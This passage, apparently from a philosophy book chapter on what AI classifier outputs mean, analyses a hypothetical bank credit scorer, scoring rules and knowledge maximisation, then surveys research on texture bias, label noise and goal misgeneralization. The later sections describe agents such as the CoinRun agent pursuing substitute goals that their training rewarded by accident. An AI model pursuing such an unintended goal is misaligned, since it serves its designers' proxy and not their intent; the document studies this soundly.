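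Eklund also doubts that we need AI to show that existing theories are too narrow. Davidson's swamp duplicate already does this, because it seems to have thoughts without having evolved. A general theory of meaning has to be right about every possible case, so a possible counterexample is as good as an actual one. Eklund even thinks the duplicate is the better example, because it resembles us so closely that it is hard to deny it has thoughts, whereas someone can always say that treating a computer's outputs as meaningful is merely convenient.

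Eklund's deeper disagreement with Cappelen and Dever is over what makes one theory of meaning correct for a given speaker or system. They think a further fact determines this, another fact determines that one, and so on without end. To Eklund, this looks like a chain of dependence of the kind many philosophers think is impossible. His alternative is a single general theory that covers every language, with theories for particular languages as special cases.

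If Eklund is right, the general theory has to cover children as well as credit scores. Suppose a teacher shows a child 1,000 animals and calls them all "horse", mistaking three donkeys for horses. Nobody thinks the child's word now means "horse, or one of those three donkeys". A supporter of the shared-property view would have to explain why such mistakes change the meaning of a network's output but not the meaning of the child's word. The obvious explanation is that the child is joining a community that already uses the word for horses, and can later learn from other people that the three animals were donkeys. SmartCredit has no comparable way to correct for Pat's mistakes, so somebody at the bank would have to find them and retrain it.

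## How the scoring rule could change the property, and the appeal to what users can know

Retraining could remove Pat's mistakes, but training depends on more than labels. Engineers also choose how to penalize an output that differs from its label. The toy network at the start used the square of the difference, and other formulas are common. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this choice could affect which property the output is about, even if every label stays the same.

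### Two penalties

SmartCredit gives each applicant a probability for each category, such as 0.8 for high risk and 0.2 for low risk. Engineers use a scoring rule, which is a loss formula for predicted probabilities, because counting only right and wrong answers would ignore how far off each probability was. Two common scoring rules are the Brier score and log loss. Let N be the number of cases, L the network's probability that a case is high risk, and A the case's label, with 1 for "high risk" and 0 for "low risk".

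Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (L − A)²

Log loss = −(1/N) × the sum of [A log L + (1 − A) log(1 − L)]

In log loss, one of the two terms is zero for each case, and the other is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct category. If an applicant's label is "high risk" and the output is 0.8, the penalty is 0.04 under the Brier score and about 0.1 under log loss, using base-10 logarithms. Lower scores are better under both rules, and perfect outputs score 0.

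The rules differ most over extreme mistakes. Cappelen and Dever take a high-risk applicant to whom the network gives a 0.01 or 0.001 probability of being high-risk. They calculate the Brier score as (1 − 0.01)² + (0 − 0.99)² = 1.9602 for 0.01, and as 1.996002 for 0.001. The log loss is 2 for the first and 3 for the second. The penalty for the worse mistake is therefore less than 2 per cent higher under the Brier score, but 50 per cent higher under log loss. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 2, while log loss has no upper limit.

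Their Brier sums add the gap for "high risk" to the gap for "low risk", but their printed formula includes only one of them. The formula would give penalties of 0.9801 and 0.998001. It halves every penalty, so the comparison stays the same.

### The bitcoin speculators

Cappelen and Dever imagine that SmartCredit does badly with people who speculate in bitcoin, because their social media activity is a poor guide to their creditworthiness. It often gives risky speculators a near-zero probability of being high risk, or safe ones a probability near one.

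They then compare two conditions for what the output is about. Under the first, it is about the simplest property that produces a reliably low Brier score against the labels. The second uses log loss instead of the Brier score. (The book calls these conditions K1 and K2, names it has already used for the shared-property and coder-intention views.) They ask us to suppose that the Brier condition makes the output about being high risk, and that the log-loss condition makes it about being "a bitcoin speculator, or a high-risk person who isn't one". Every speculator has this second property, even one who is certain to repay.

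The book assumes this difference without deriving it from the formulas. Whether the difference follows from them depends on what it means for a property to produce a score, which can be understood in at least two ways.

We could predict the labels from the property by assigning 1 to everyone who has it and 0 to everyone else. If the labels are accurate, being high risk predicts them perfectly and scores 0 under both rules. The disjunctive property assigns 1 to every safe speculator, whose label is 0. The penalty for each of these errors is 1 under the one-category Brier formula and infinite under log loss, so log loss rules out the property it was supposed to favour. The idea works better for Pat's three mistaken labels. Being high risk mispredicts A, B and C, which hardly affects an average Brier score over thousands of cases but makes the log loss infinite. Log loss would then require a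 property that fits every label, such as "high risk, or one of A, B and C".

Alternatively, we could compare the property with the network's outputs. Suppose there are 30 safe speculators, and the network gives ten of them a 0.999 chance of being high risk and the other 20 a chance of 0.1. If the output is about being high risk, all 30 should have received 0. If it is about the disjunctive property, all 30 should have received 1. Everyone else has both properties or neither, so only these 30 affect the comparison. Their total penalties, using the one-category Brier formula, are:

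| Property | Brier | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 10.2 | 30.9 |
| Speculator, or high-risk non-speculator | 16.2 | 20.0 |

Here the Brier score favours "high risk" and log loss favours the disjunctive property, as the book supposes. But the result depends on the numbers. If the network gives the ten speculators a chance of 0.9 and the other 20 a chance of 0.001, both rules favour "high risk".

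The table also compares the two rules on a single network and leaves out how engineers trained it. The book's conditions allow this, because neither condition requires the scoring rule in the theory of meaning to be the one that engineers used in training. If training anchors the output, it would be natural to use the same rule in the theory and in training. We then need to know how the rule affects a network during training.

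### What the scoring rule changes in training

The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities give the best expected score. Suppose 30 out of every 100 applicants of a certain kind default. If the network gives each of them a 0.3 probability of default, its average Brier penalty is 0.21. If it gives them 0.2 or 0.4, the penalty rises to 0.22. Under log loss, the average penalty is 0.265 at 0.3, about 0.278 at 0.2, and about 0.275 at 0.4.

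The calculation is similar for any true probability p. If the network outputs q, its expected Brier penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q = p. For log loss, setting the slope of the expected penalty to zero gives the same answer.

Not every scoring rule has this feature. Suppose engineers used the gap between output and label without squaring it. For the same applicants, the average penalty would be 0.42 for an output of 0.3, but only 0.3 for an output of 0. Training would push the network towards 0 for any group in which fewer than half default, and towards 1 for any group in which more than half do. Its output would then arguably be about which outcome is more likely, rather than how likely default is. So a scoring rule can affect what a network learns to output, but the two rules in the book don't differ in this way.

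If SmartCredit can recognise speculators but has no information about which of them will default, both rules reward it for assigning every speculator the group's average default rate. Its extreme errors suggest that it hasn't learned this, perhaps because the training set contained few speculators or because nothing in the files identifies them. The two rules can lead to different outputs only when something limits the network, such as too little data, too simple a model or unfinished training.

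The choice of scoring rule can matter when the model is limited in what it can output. For example, two equal groups of applicants have true default rates of 0.5 and 0.01, but the model can't score them separately, and if it outputs q for the riskier group, it must output q² for the safer one. No value of q fits both groups, since 0.5 would give the safer group 0.25, and 0.1, which fits the safer group, is far too low for the riskier one. Under the Brier score, the best q is about 0.39, which gives the safer group 0.15. Under log loss, it is about 0.34, which gives the safer group 0.12. Log loss comes closer for the safer group because it penalises a gap of a given size more heavily when the true rate is near 0 or 1.

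A bank that refuses anyone above 0.35 would turn away the whole riskier group if engineers trained the model with the Brier score, and nobody if they used log loss. The scoring rule can therefore affect who gets a loan. But both models give inaccurate estimates of the same thing, the rate of default. We can say that one is closer for the riskier group and the other for the safer group only because we compare both with that rate. If the model can give each group its own score, training will produce 0.5 and 0.01 under either rule.

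Training with the squared penalty can also stall after a very confident mistake. Many classifiers produce their final probability by passing a total through an S-shaped curve that is almost flat near 0 and 1. When such a network gives a high-risk applicant 0.01, the slope of the squared penalty with respect to that total is about a fiftieth of the slope of log loss (with natural logarithms). Gradient descent changes the network in proportion to the slope, so a small slope means a small change. This supports Cappelen and Dever's remark that log loss makes a system more likely to avoid extreme errors. It doesn't support the further conclusion that the system represents a different property, since a student who corrects bad mistakes slowly is still studying the same subject.

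### The simplest property

Both of the book's conditions select the simplest property with a reliably low score. Without "simplest", they would allow any property that fits the labels, including properties that list people by name. But the book gives no measure of simplicity. We could count the words in an English definition, the columns of the bank's table that a rule uses, or the neurons a network needs to compute it. These measures can rank properties differently, and we saw with "grue" that the first two depend on the language or table we start from.

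Lewis's appeal to natural properties has the same difficulty. Kawczyński (2026), in *Biosemantics and Magnetism as Metametasemantic Theories*, collects the main complaints. Hartry Field and Mark Wilson objected that without a strict definition of naturalness, people have to rely on their own intuitions, which differ. Scott Soames saw a risk of circularity, since we might call a property natural because words refer to it and then say that words refer to it because it is natural. "Simplest" could become circular in the same way if we called "high risk" simpler than its rivals only because we expect the output to mean that.

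"Reliably low" needs a definition too. Suppose being high risk has a Brier score of 0.05 against the labels and having missed a payment has 0.08. Having missed a payment is the simpler property by most measures. If a score below 0.1 counts as low, both properties qualify and the output is about the simpler one, but if the limit is 0.06, only being high risk qualifies. The choice of limit can therefore matter at least as much as the choice between the Brier score and log loss.

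### From the speaker's knowledge to the user's

To choose between the two conditions, Cappelen and Dever ask what we want a theory of meaning to do, rather than looking more closely at the formulas. They call this inquiry meta-metasemantics because it is one level above metasemantics. If Kripke is right about names, for example, a meta-metasemantic question is why the causal chain, rather than the descriptions in the speaker's head, should matter.

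Their answer adapts a principle from Timothy Williamson's *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). In their version of his example, a man called Alex (not the owner of the pet rock) thinks he can read people's characters in their faces. He looks at a woman called Bea and says that she is F, G and H. She is none of these, but by coincidence all three are true of Ceres, a woman on the other side of the world. Alex also says, "She is in front of me."

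Three of Alex's four beliefs are true if "she" refers to Ceres, but only one is true if it refers to Bea. A principle that maximised true belief would therefore make Ceres the referent, which is clearly wrong. Williamson proposed maximising knowledge instead. Alex can see that Bea is in front of him, so he knows one thing if he is talking about her. If he is talking about Ceres, he knows nothing, because his three true beliefs are lucky guesses.

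The principle is meant to explain why only some causes matter for reference. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, describes a photograph of an Alpine valley on a computer screen. Glaciers shaped the valley and liquid crystals display the picture, so both help cause the viewer's thought, but the thought is about the valley. On Williamson's view, a causal link lets someone refer to a thing roughly when the link is a way of getting to know about that thing.

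SmartCredit may not know anything, so Cappelen and Dever would choose the theory of meaning that gives the most knowledge to the interpreters, such as the bank's staff, instead of the system. Their reason is that we attribute content to AI systems largely to learn things ourselves. They don't offer a general theory to justify this change, and they allow that AI systems might have interests of their own and interpret us by a different principle. In their later paper, they mention that one could instead keep to the system's own states and look for a more general way of tracking evidence, of which human knowledge is only one kind.

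The interpreter's version still gives the right result for Alex. Someone listening to him on the telephone could learn that Bea is in front of him, but couldn't learn anything about Ceres from his guesses. It also explains why the bank can't make 550 mean that Lucie will catch influenza. Staff who read the number that way would learn nothing about influenza, however firmly they agreed on it.

### How the bank's business affects the meaning

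Cappelen and Dever think that the choice between "high risk" and the disjunctive property may depend on how many speculators apply. Suppose SmartCredit rates 100 people as high risk. Sixty are speculators, only 20 of whom are high risk, and the other 40 are high-risk non-speculators. The output is correct for 60 people if it means "high risk", and for all 100 if it means "speculator, or high-risk non-speculator". Staff could rely on the output under the disjunctive reading, but they could hardly claim to know that someone was high risk from an output that is wrong about that 40 per cent of the time.

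If only two of the 100 people are speculators, and one of them is safe, the output is right about 99 people on the first reading and still right about all 100 on the disjunctive one. "High risk" now seems the better reading because it is more informative. Anyone who is high risk also has the disjunctive property, but the reverse is not true.

Cappelen and Dever also consider what the bank does with the output. Suppose the bank never lends to speculators, and SmartCredit rates both Lucie and a speculator called Simon as high risk. The bank will refuse Simon anyway, so it needs the output only to decide about Lucie. They argue that "high risk" is the better reading here, because being a bad risk is a good reason to refuse her, while being "a bad risk or a speculator" isn't. If the bank does lend to speculators, it also has to decide about Simon. The disjunctive reading then has some advantage,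 since it at least gives the staff a true belief about how to classify him.

The argument about Lucie is not convincing. A bank whose policy is to refuse all speculators has good reason to refuse anyone who is either high risk or a speculator. To apply that policy, it has to know who speculates. If it knows that Lucie doesn't, it can infer on the disjunctive reading that she is high risk. Its staff would then know the same thing about her on both readings.

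The principle could be more useful for the choice that matters most to Lucie, between the risk of default and the assessors' opinion. Suppose 94 outputs in 100 match what an assessor would say, while 80 match the applicant's actual risk of default. Counting correct outputs favours the assessors' opinion. But the bank can do more with knowledge about default, because it loses money when applicants default. Cappelen and Dever recognise this kind of conflict in another example, an AI system that forecasts "the economy" from data about the whole United States but is most accurate about California. They say its meaning may depend on whether users care more about precise knowledge or general knowledge. So to maximise knowledge, we first have to decide how to weigh different pieces of it.

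Simply counting the sentences that express knowledge can assign a name to the wrong person, as Al-Khalfa shows in *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge*. A man meets a butcher called Jones. The next day he sees Smith raking leaves, mistakes him for Jones and learns a lot about him. In one version of the case, 12 of the man's sentences express knowledge if "Jones" refers to Smith, and only 7 do if it refers to Jones. Counting would therefore make "Jones" refer to Smith, but mistaking Smith for Jones for a day shouldn't change whom the name refers to.

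Al-Khalfa then counts the different facts the man knows, rather than counting his sentences. This gives seven for Jones and five for Smith, the right result. But the two tie at seven once the man can refer to Jones as "that guy", because he can then express everything he knows about Jones without using the name. The bank's list of speculators causes a similar problem for the interpreter's version. If the staff can work out the same facts from their other records, changing the meaning of SmartCredit's output doesn't increase what they know.

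### The same network at two banks

If content depends on the users' situation, the same network could mean different things at two banks. Suppose both banks buy identical copies of SmartCredit, and one has many speculators among its applicants while the other has few. Simon, a safe speculator, applies to both, and both copies rate him as high risk. The output would be correct at the bank with many speculators and wrong at the bank with few.

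An externalist can accept some cases like this, such as Burge's arthritis example. But Burge's two communities use the word differently, whereas the staff at both banks may use "high risk" in the same way and may not even know how many speculators have applied. It would be strange if an output printed on Friday became correct on Monday because many speculators had applied over the weekend.

Siantonas raises a similar problem for Williamson's own principle. Beatrice lives in Europe before anyone there has heard of Australia's black swans, and she believes that all swans are white. Her belief can be knowledge only if her word "swan" is limited to European swans, so the principle favours that meaning. Later she hears about the black swans and agrees that some swans are black. The principle now favours a wider meaning, although it is more natural to say that she meant the same thing all along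 and has corrected a mistake. Siantonas concludes that we should choose the interpretation that gives a person the best dispositions to gain knowledge, rather than the one that gives them the most knowledge. For SmartCredit, this could mean choosing a reading that would serve users well across many banks, which would make the meaning less sensitive to who applied last week.

The interpreter's version also tends to remove errors when they are most common. A bank with many speculators has the most to lose from SmartCredit's errors about them, but at such a bank the principle favours a reading on which those outputs are correct. A manager who discovered that 40 of the 60 speculators were safe would want to retrain the network, not conclude that its outputs had been correct in some other sense.

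With a human speaker, other uses of the same word limit this kind of reinterpretation. Siantonas imagines Tom, who says that all bloofs are verns, that all verns are miggles, and that some bloofs are not miggles. Whatever these words mean, at least one of his statements is false if each word keeps the same meaning throughout. People use their concepts in thousands of connected beliefs, so no interpretation can make them right about everything. SmartCredit only applies a single label to each applicant, and its output contains nothing else about high-risk people that could conflict with its ratings. An interpreter is therefore much freer to explain away its mistakes.

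### Whether knowledge presupposes meaning

A possible objection is that the principle is circular, since the staff can learn from SmartCredit that Lucie is high risk only if they take its output to be about risk, and the principle was supposed to explain what the output is about. This is less of a problem for Cappelen and Dever than for someone who wants to explain all meaning through knowledge, because the staff's own thoughts about risk already have content. We can ask how much the staff would know if they adopted each candidate reading, without assuming that any of them is right. The answer depends on how reliable the outputs are on that reading.

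But this reply makes the output resemble the rings in a tree trunk. A forester can use the rings to learn both the tree's age and which summers were dry, without having to choose one of these as what the rings mean. Similarly, the bank could use SmartCredit's output as evidence about both default and assessors' opinions, provided it checks how well the output matches each. If the bank can have both kinds of knowledge, the amount of knowledge is no reason to say that the output means only default or only assessors' opinions.

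Reference also seems possible without knowledge. *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization* (McGlynn 2012) gives an example in which Jane has taken a hallucinogenic drug and seems to see several people in a room. Only one of them, Helen, is real. Jane happens to look at Helen and thinks, "She is freckled," which is true. McGlynn argues that Jane is thinking about Helen but doesn't know that Helen is freckled, since Jane could easily have looked at one of the imaginary people.

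Williamson had suggested, in reply to a different example, that a link may be enough for reference if it could provide knowledge in similar circumstances. McGlynn can't find a counterexample to this, but thinks it weakens the connection between reference and knowledge so much that little of interest is left. Siantonas defends it because it still separates relevant causes from irrelevant ones. Once the drug wore off, Jane could easily learn about Helen through the same thought, whereas she would need a new thought to learn about somebody in the next room.

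A bad classifier is in a similar position to Jane. If the coder labelled the applicants by tossing a coin, users can't learn anything from the output on any reading. All the readings then tie, so we can't use the principle to show that the classifier is a useless detector of risk rather than of influenza. To ask what users would learn from a better version of the network, we would have to know whether that version would be better at detecting risk or influenza, and the coder's intention seems to settle that.

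### Choosing between theories of meaning

Cappelen and Dever say that many questions about copied and retrained programs "do not have predetermined answers" and that speakers may settle them as AI becomes a more established part of life, perhaps over a century. They don't say this about scoring rules, but they could. There might then be no fact yet about whether SmartCredit is wrong about Simon. Saying so would be honest, but it wouldn't help a customer who is disputing a refusal today.

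It would also be a failure by the standard Kawczyński proposes for theories at this level. Under its four criteria, such a theory should determine which interpretation is correct, rest on facts outside language, provide a way to compare theories of meaning, and let different theories apply to different parts of language. A theory that leaves any case undetermined fails the first criterion, which Kawczyński treats as all or nothing. The other three are matters of degree.

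Knowledge maximisation does well on the last criterion, since Cappelen and Dever use it with one theory for "high risk" and another for the name "Lucie". It fails the first if users' interests can conflict, as in the California example. But the first criterion may be too strict. Kripke left open what people would say about a pile that was half gold and half pyrites, and few would reject his account of "gold" for that reason.

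Kawczyński thinks two other theories, Lewis's and Ruth Millikan's, pass the first criterion. Millikan explains meaning by the biological functions that evolution gave our ways of representing things. Kawczyński prefers her theory because evolutionary biology provides firmer grounds for comparison than an undefined notion of naturalness. Millikan's theory would need some adjustment for SmartCredit, which was designed and trained by engineers rather than evolved.

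In their later paper, Cappelen and Dever put less weight on the amount of knowledge and more on what contents are for. They imagine an AI system that guides the world economy and whose outputs have strange contents, namely probabilities over strategies in certain games. These would count as contents because they allow us to assess the system by how well it does its job. On this test, SmartCredit's output should be about something the bank can use to judge whether SmartCredit is doing well. The disjunctive property is a poor candidate, because a bank that used it as the standard would never find out that its network was bad at judging speculators. The assessors' opinion is a reasonable standard if the bank bought the network to save on assessors' salaries, and default is a better one if it bought the network to avoid bad loans.

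## What classifiers learned when labels and intentions came apart

Pat and the bitcoin speculators are invented, but researchers have studied the same problem in real networks. They train a network on examples whose labels fit two properties equally well, then test it on new cases that have only one of those properties. The network often classifies these cases in a way that nobody intended.

### Shape and texture

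A cat in an ordinary photograph has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a network that learns to answer "cat" from photographs could be responding to either. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tried to find out which, using four convolutional networks. These networks detect small patterns in an image and combine them layer by layer. All four had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers made 1,280 images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and showed them to the networks and to human volunteers.

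When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, the figure was 22.1 per cent. The other three networks' answers also matched the texture more often than the shape.

The training photographs had not ruled out classifying by texture. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that could use only patches nine pixels wide, far too small to contain an animal's outline. It still had the right category among its five best guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. They then repainted all the photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. When they trained ResNet-50 on these images, its share of shape answers rose to 81 per cent.

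Both trainings used the same labels, so on the coder-intention view the output "elephant" means elephant after either one. On the shared-property view, repainting rules out texture as a candidate for what the output means, because the original photographs of elephants share both a texture and a shape, while the repainted ones share only the shape.

Later work has weakened the finding about texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the hybrid images were biased towards texture, because the borrowed texture filled the background as well as the object and brought bits of outline with it. The volunteers answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

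Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of making two compete. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy when they smoothed away the texture, and 83 per cent when they cut each image into a coarse grid and shuffled the squares, which destroys the overall shape. With a finer grid, which also breaks up small shapes such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76. So the network relied mostly on local shape, which the original experiment had not tested separately. A ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62 per cent with the finer grid.

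The scoring has problems too. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing background texture from the hybrid images raised the shape scores of 86 networks, though the shapes had not changed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20. When they let networks choose from all 1,000 categories, the answers matched the shape for 4 per cent of the hybrid images and the texture for 21 per cent, so most answers matched neither. Newer designs may also differ from the four that Geirhos and colleagues tested. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that most of the recent networks it examined hold enough information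 about shape to tell an object from its background without texture.

Such experiments can only distinguish between properties that somebody thought to separate. In 2018, classifiers were found to rely more on texture than on overall shape, and in 2025, more on local shape than on texture. Kripke's sceptic would expect further experiments to keep adding properties to this list.

### The coin at the end of the level

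Other experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards instead of labels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which in training always lay at the far right, next to a wall.

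When the researchers then put the coin in other places, the agent usually ran straight past it to the end of the level. It still jumped and dodged well, so it hadn't just broken down in an unfamiliar setting. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong goal.

"Go to the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall" had all earned the same rewards in training. To separate the last two, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the agent's second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is coming, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and these were much the same whether or not a coin was on the screen. The agent's movements therefore fitted "go right", while the critic's estimates fitted "go to the wall", although both came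 from the same training on the same levels. A theory based only on the training cases, or only on what the designers meant by the reward, gives no obvious way to distinguish the two.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 new levels. The agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of them, only slightly more often than a program that moved and jumped to the right at random, which got it in 55.5 per cent.

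Varying the coin's position even a little in training helps the agent learn to find it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could also find coins in the rest of the level.

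In one of the DeepMind researchers' own examples, an agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do this by following a partner that knew the order. The researchers then gave it a partner that always chose a wrong order. The agent kept following and collecting penalties, and did far worse than if it had moved at random. The penalties were part of its input, so it had the information it needed to stop following.

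Another example involved no rewards. The language model Gopher received a prompt with ten worked examples of a computer evaluating an expression with two unknowns, such as j + o − 6. In each, the computer first asked the user for both values. Gopher performed well on expressions with one or three unknowns, but given 6 + 2, which has none, it generated a question about the value of 6. The ten examples fit both "ask for every unknown value" and "ask at least one question before answering", although the instructions above them fit the first better.

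In a third example, the training contained evidence against the wrong goal, but not enough. An agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. It never received a reward for a shield. It trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields it no longer needed when it could have been gathering apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps did not have this problem.

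Shah and colleagues warn that they designed many of their examples to produce these failures, so the examples reveal little about how common they are. A theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) helps explain when such failures can occur. Suppose an agent can score between 0 and 1 on each level, and the coin is away from the end in one level out of 100. An agent that always runs right loses at most one point on that level and nothing on the others, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once the agent's average is within 0.01 of the best, it can produce an agent that ignores coins.

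Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend a training method in which a second program looks for the levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. If the agent ignores the coin, the second program moves the coin until running right no longer leads to the reward. In their tests, this reduced the problem but did not always remove it. The method assumes that the reward is correct on the rare levels. To use it for SmartCredit, the bank would have to find the unusual files, such as Lucie's, and have somebody label them correctly. Before anyone could do that labeling, the bank would have to decide whether the label applies to likely defaulters or to people an assessor would distrust.

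### Training on wrong labels

The labels and rewards in these experiments were accurate, unlike Pat's labels for A, B and C. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by contrast, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave a random label to every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Several networks learned to reproduce all the random labels but did no better than chance on new images. On ImageNet, a network reproduced 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels.

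A large network can therefore easily memorise three mistakes, but that does not show that the mistakes affect its outputs for anyone else. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to classify handwritten digits. For each correctly labelled image, they added 100 with random labels. Some random labels are right by luck, so about 11 labels in every 101 were correct, compared with about 10 if all had been random. The best network still classified more than 90 per cent of new digits correctly.

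The network could do this because the wrong labels were spread over nine digits. Images of a 3 were labelled "3" slightly more often than they were labelled as any other digit, and with enough images the network could learn from that small difference. Noisier labels meant that it needed more correct ones: about 2,000 when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. When the wrong labels were concentrated on particular digits, the networks still learned to classify the digits correctly until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one.

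This is a hard case for the shared-property view. In the noisiest training set, only about one in nine of the images labelled "3" was a 3. These images had no relevant property in common, and Kripke's "almost all" clause doesn't help when almost all of them are bad samples. Yet the network learned to recognise 3s. As with the bank's default records, it could learn from a difference between rates, because 3s were labelled "3" more often than other digits were. The coder-intention view does better if we count only the people who labelled the original images, since nobody meant anything by the random labels.

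Pat's three mistakes among 1,000 high-risk labels are minor by comparison. A network trained on Pat's files would probably treat new applicants almost exactly as if the three labels had been right. Unless it has memorised A's file, it may rate A as low risk. The shared-property view then has to count the network's failure to copy Pat's mistake as an error, because A has the property of being either high risk or one of A, B and C.

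If the network has memorised the file, it will rate A as high risk when A applies again with the same details. But its inputs don't include names, so it would give the same rating to a stranger with A's income, debts and payment history, who may be neither high risk nor one of the three. So even a network that has memorised Pat's mistakes doesn't sort people by the disjunctive property.

Mistakes that follow a pattern, like Pat's 40 wrongly marked freelancers, are more dangerous. If the files contain 400 reliable freelancers with similar details, the correct label is still much more common, and the network will probably give the next such freelancer a low risk. If there are only 50, the wrong label is four times as common as the right one, and the network will learn to rate such people as high risk. Pat's intention and the number of mistakes are the same in both cases.

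A network can memorise its training labels without losing what it has learned about the majority pattern. According to *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026), networks trained on corrupted labels do better on new cases early in training and get worse as they fit the labels more closely. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Eighty per cent of the labels were wrong, and the networks memorised these faster than the right ones. But Liu and Lu could extract an internal structure that gave almost perfect answers to new problems. Fitting the wrong labels had kept this structure from showing in the outputs. Someone who judged these networks only by their answers would have said, like Kripke's sceptic, that they weren't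 doing arithmetic.

Engineers usually find a network's mistakes with a test set, but test sets have wrong labels too. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten standard test sets, then showed each flagged item to five people. They estimated that on average at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in a test set were wrong, and about 6 per cent of the labels on ImageNet's test images.

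On the mislabelled images, larger networks matched the original labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. The larger networks were better at reproducing the labellers' systematic mistakes. A bank that chose between two versions of SmartCredit by how often each agreed with the assessors could likewise buy the one that had learned more of the assessors' prejudices.

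A more recent estimate, from Guo's *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), puts ImageNet's label error rate higher, at 11.1 per cent. Guo also examined the 1,892 test images that all 66 classifiers got wrong and found that 61 per cent had the wrong label.

When researchers find a tiger labeled "cheetah", they correct the label, as the bank would correct Pat's. This supports the coder-intention view as an account of how people treat labels. It is weaker evidence about what the networks represent, because "cheetah" had a meaning in English before anyone trained a network on it.

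### Which of the fitting functions a network learns

When many functions fit the labels, the one that training produces depends partly on a bias towards simple functions that exists before training begins. Chris Mingard and colleagues studied this bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), using inputs with seven yes-or-no entries. There are 128 such inputs and about 3 × 10³⁸ ways of dividing them into two groups. Almost all of these divisions have no pattern, but a network with random weights produces simple divisions far more often than picking at random would. When the researchers altered the starting weights in a way that weakened this bias, the trained networks did worse on new inputs.

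The classifier with 32 kinds of applicant is a small version of the same system. Of the 4,096 properties that fit its 20 labels, a network is much more likely to learn one that uses one or two columns than one that combines all five in a complicated way. Training seems to follow a similar order. *ChronoSelect* (2025) summarizes earlier research as finding that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share and only later fit the exceptions, although Liu and Lu's arithmetic networks did not follow this order.

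This helps explain why networks rarely behave like someone who means quus, but it doesn't make them learn what their designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or brings rewards more often, and "go right" is simpler than "find the coin".

It is also hard to predict which of two properties a network will learn more easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour seemed to matter more than shape. Brown and Young (2026) ran a much larger version in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents on objects such as a red cross or a black ring, tested them on 276 pairs of objects, and found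 that shape usually mattered more than colour.

The agents' choices were fairly orderly, even between objects that had not appeared in their training. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, and those scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. The choices also depended on training history. Most of the agents were trained on one object and then on another, and they kept some preference for features of the first object even when the second had none of them. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Neither the shared-property view nor the coder-intention view specifies which stage of training counts.

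The network's own bias might supply the measure of which properties are natural that Lewis's theory needs. Researchers can measure this bias, and it could also provide the definition of "simplest" that Cappelen and Dever's conditions about scoring rules need. But the bias depends on how the designers present the input. If the bank replaced the column "missed a payment" with "matched", as in the earlier example, the network would presumably become more likely to learn the rule about matched applicants. The proposal would also count too few things as errors, since it implies that the CoinRun agent made no mistake in leaving the coin behind.

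### Training rivals and asking a person to choose

Engineers can train several functions that fit the labels but disagree elsewhere, rather than rely on training to find the intended one. Armstrong and colleagues describe two such methods. Damien Teney and colleagues train a collection of networks and penalise them for relying on the same features. DivDis, by Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn, gives one network several outputs. All of them have to match the labels, and training penalises the network if one output can be predicted from another on additional unlabelled cases.

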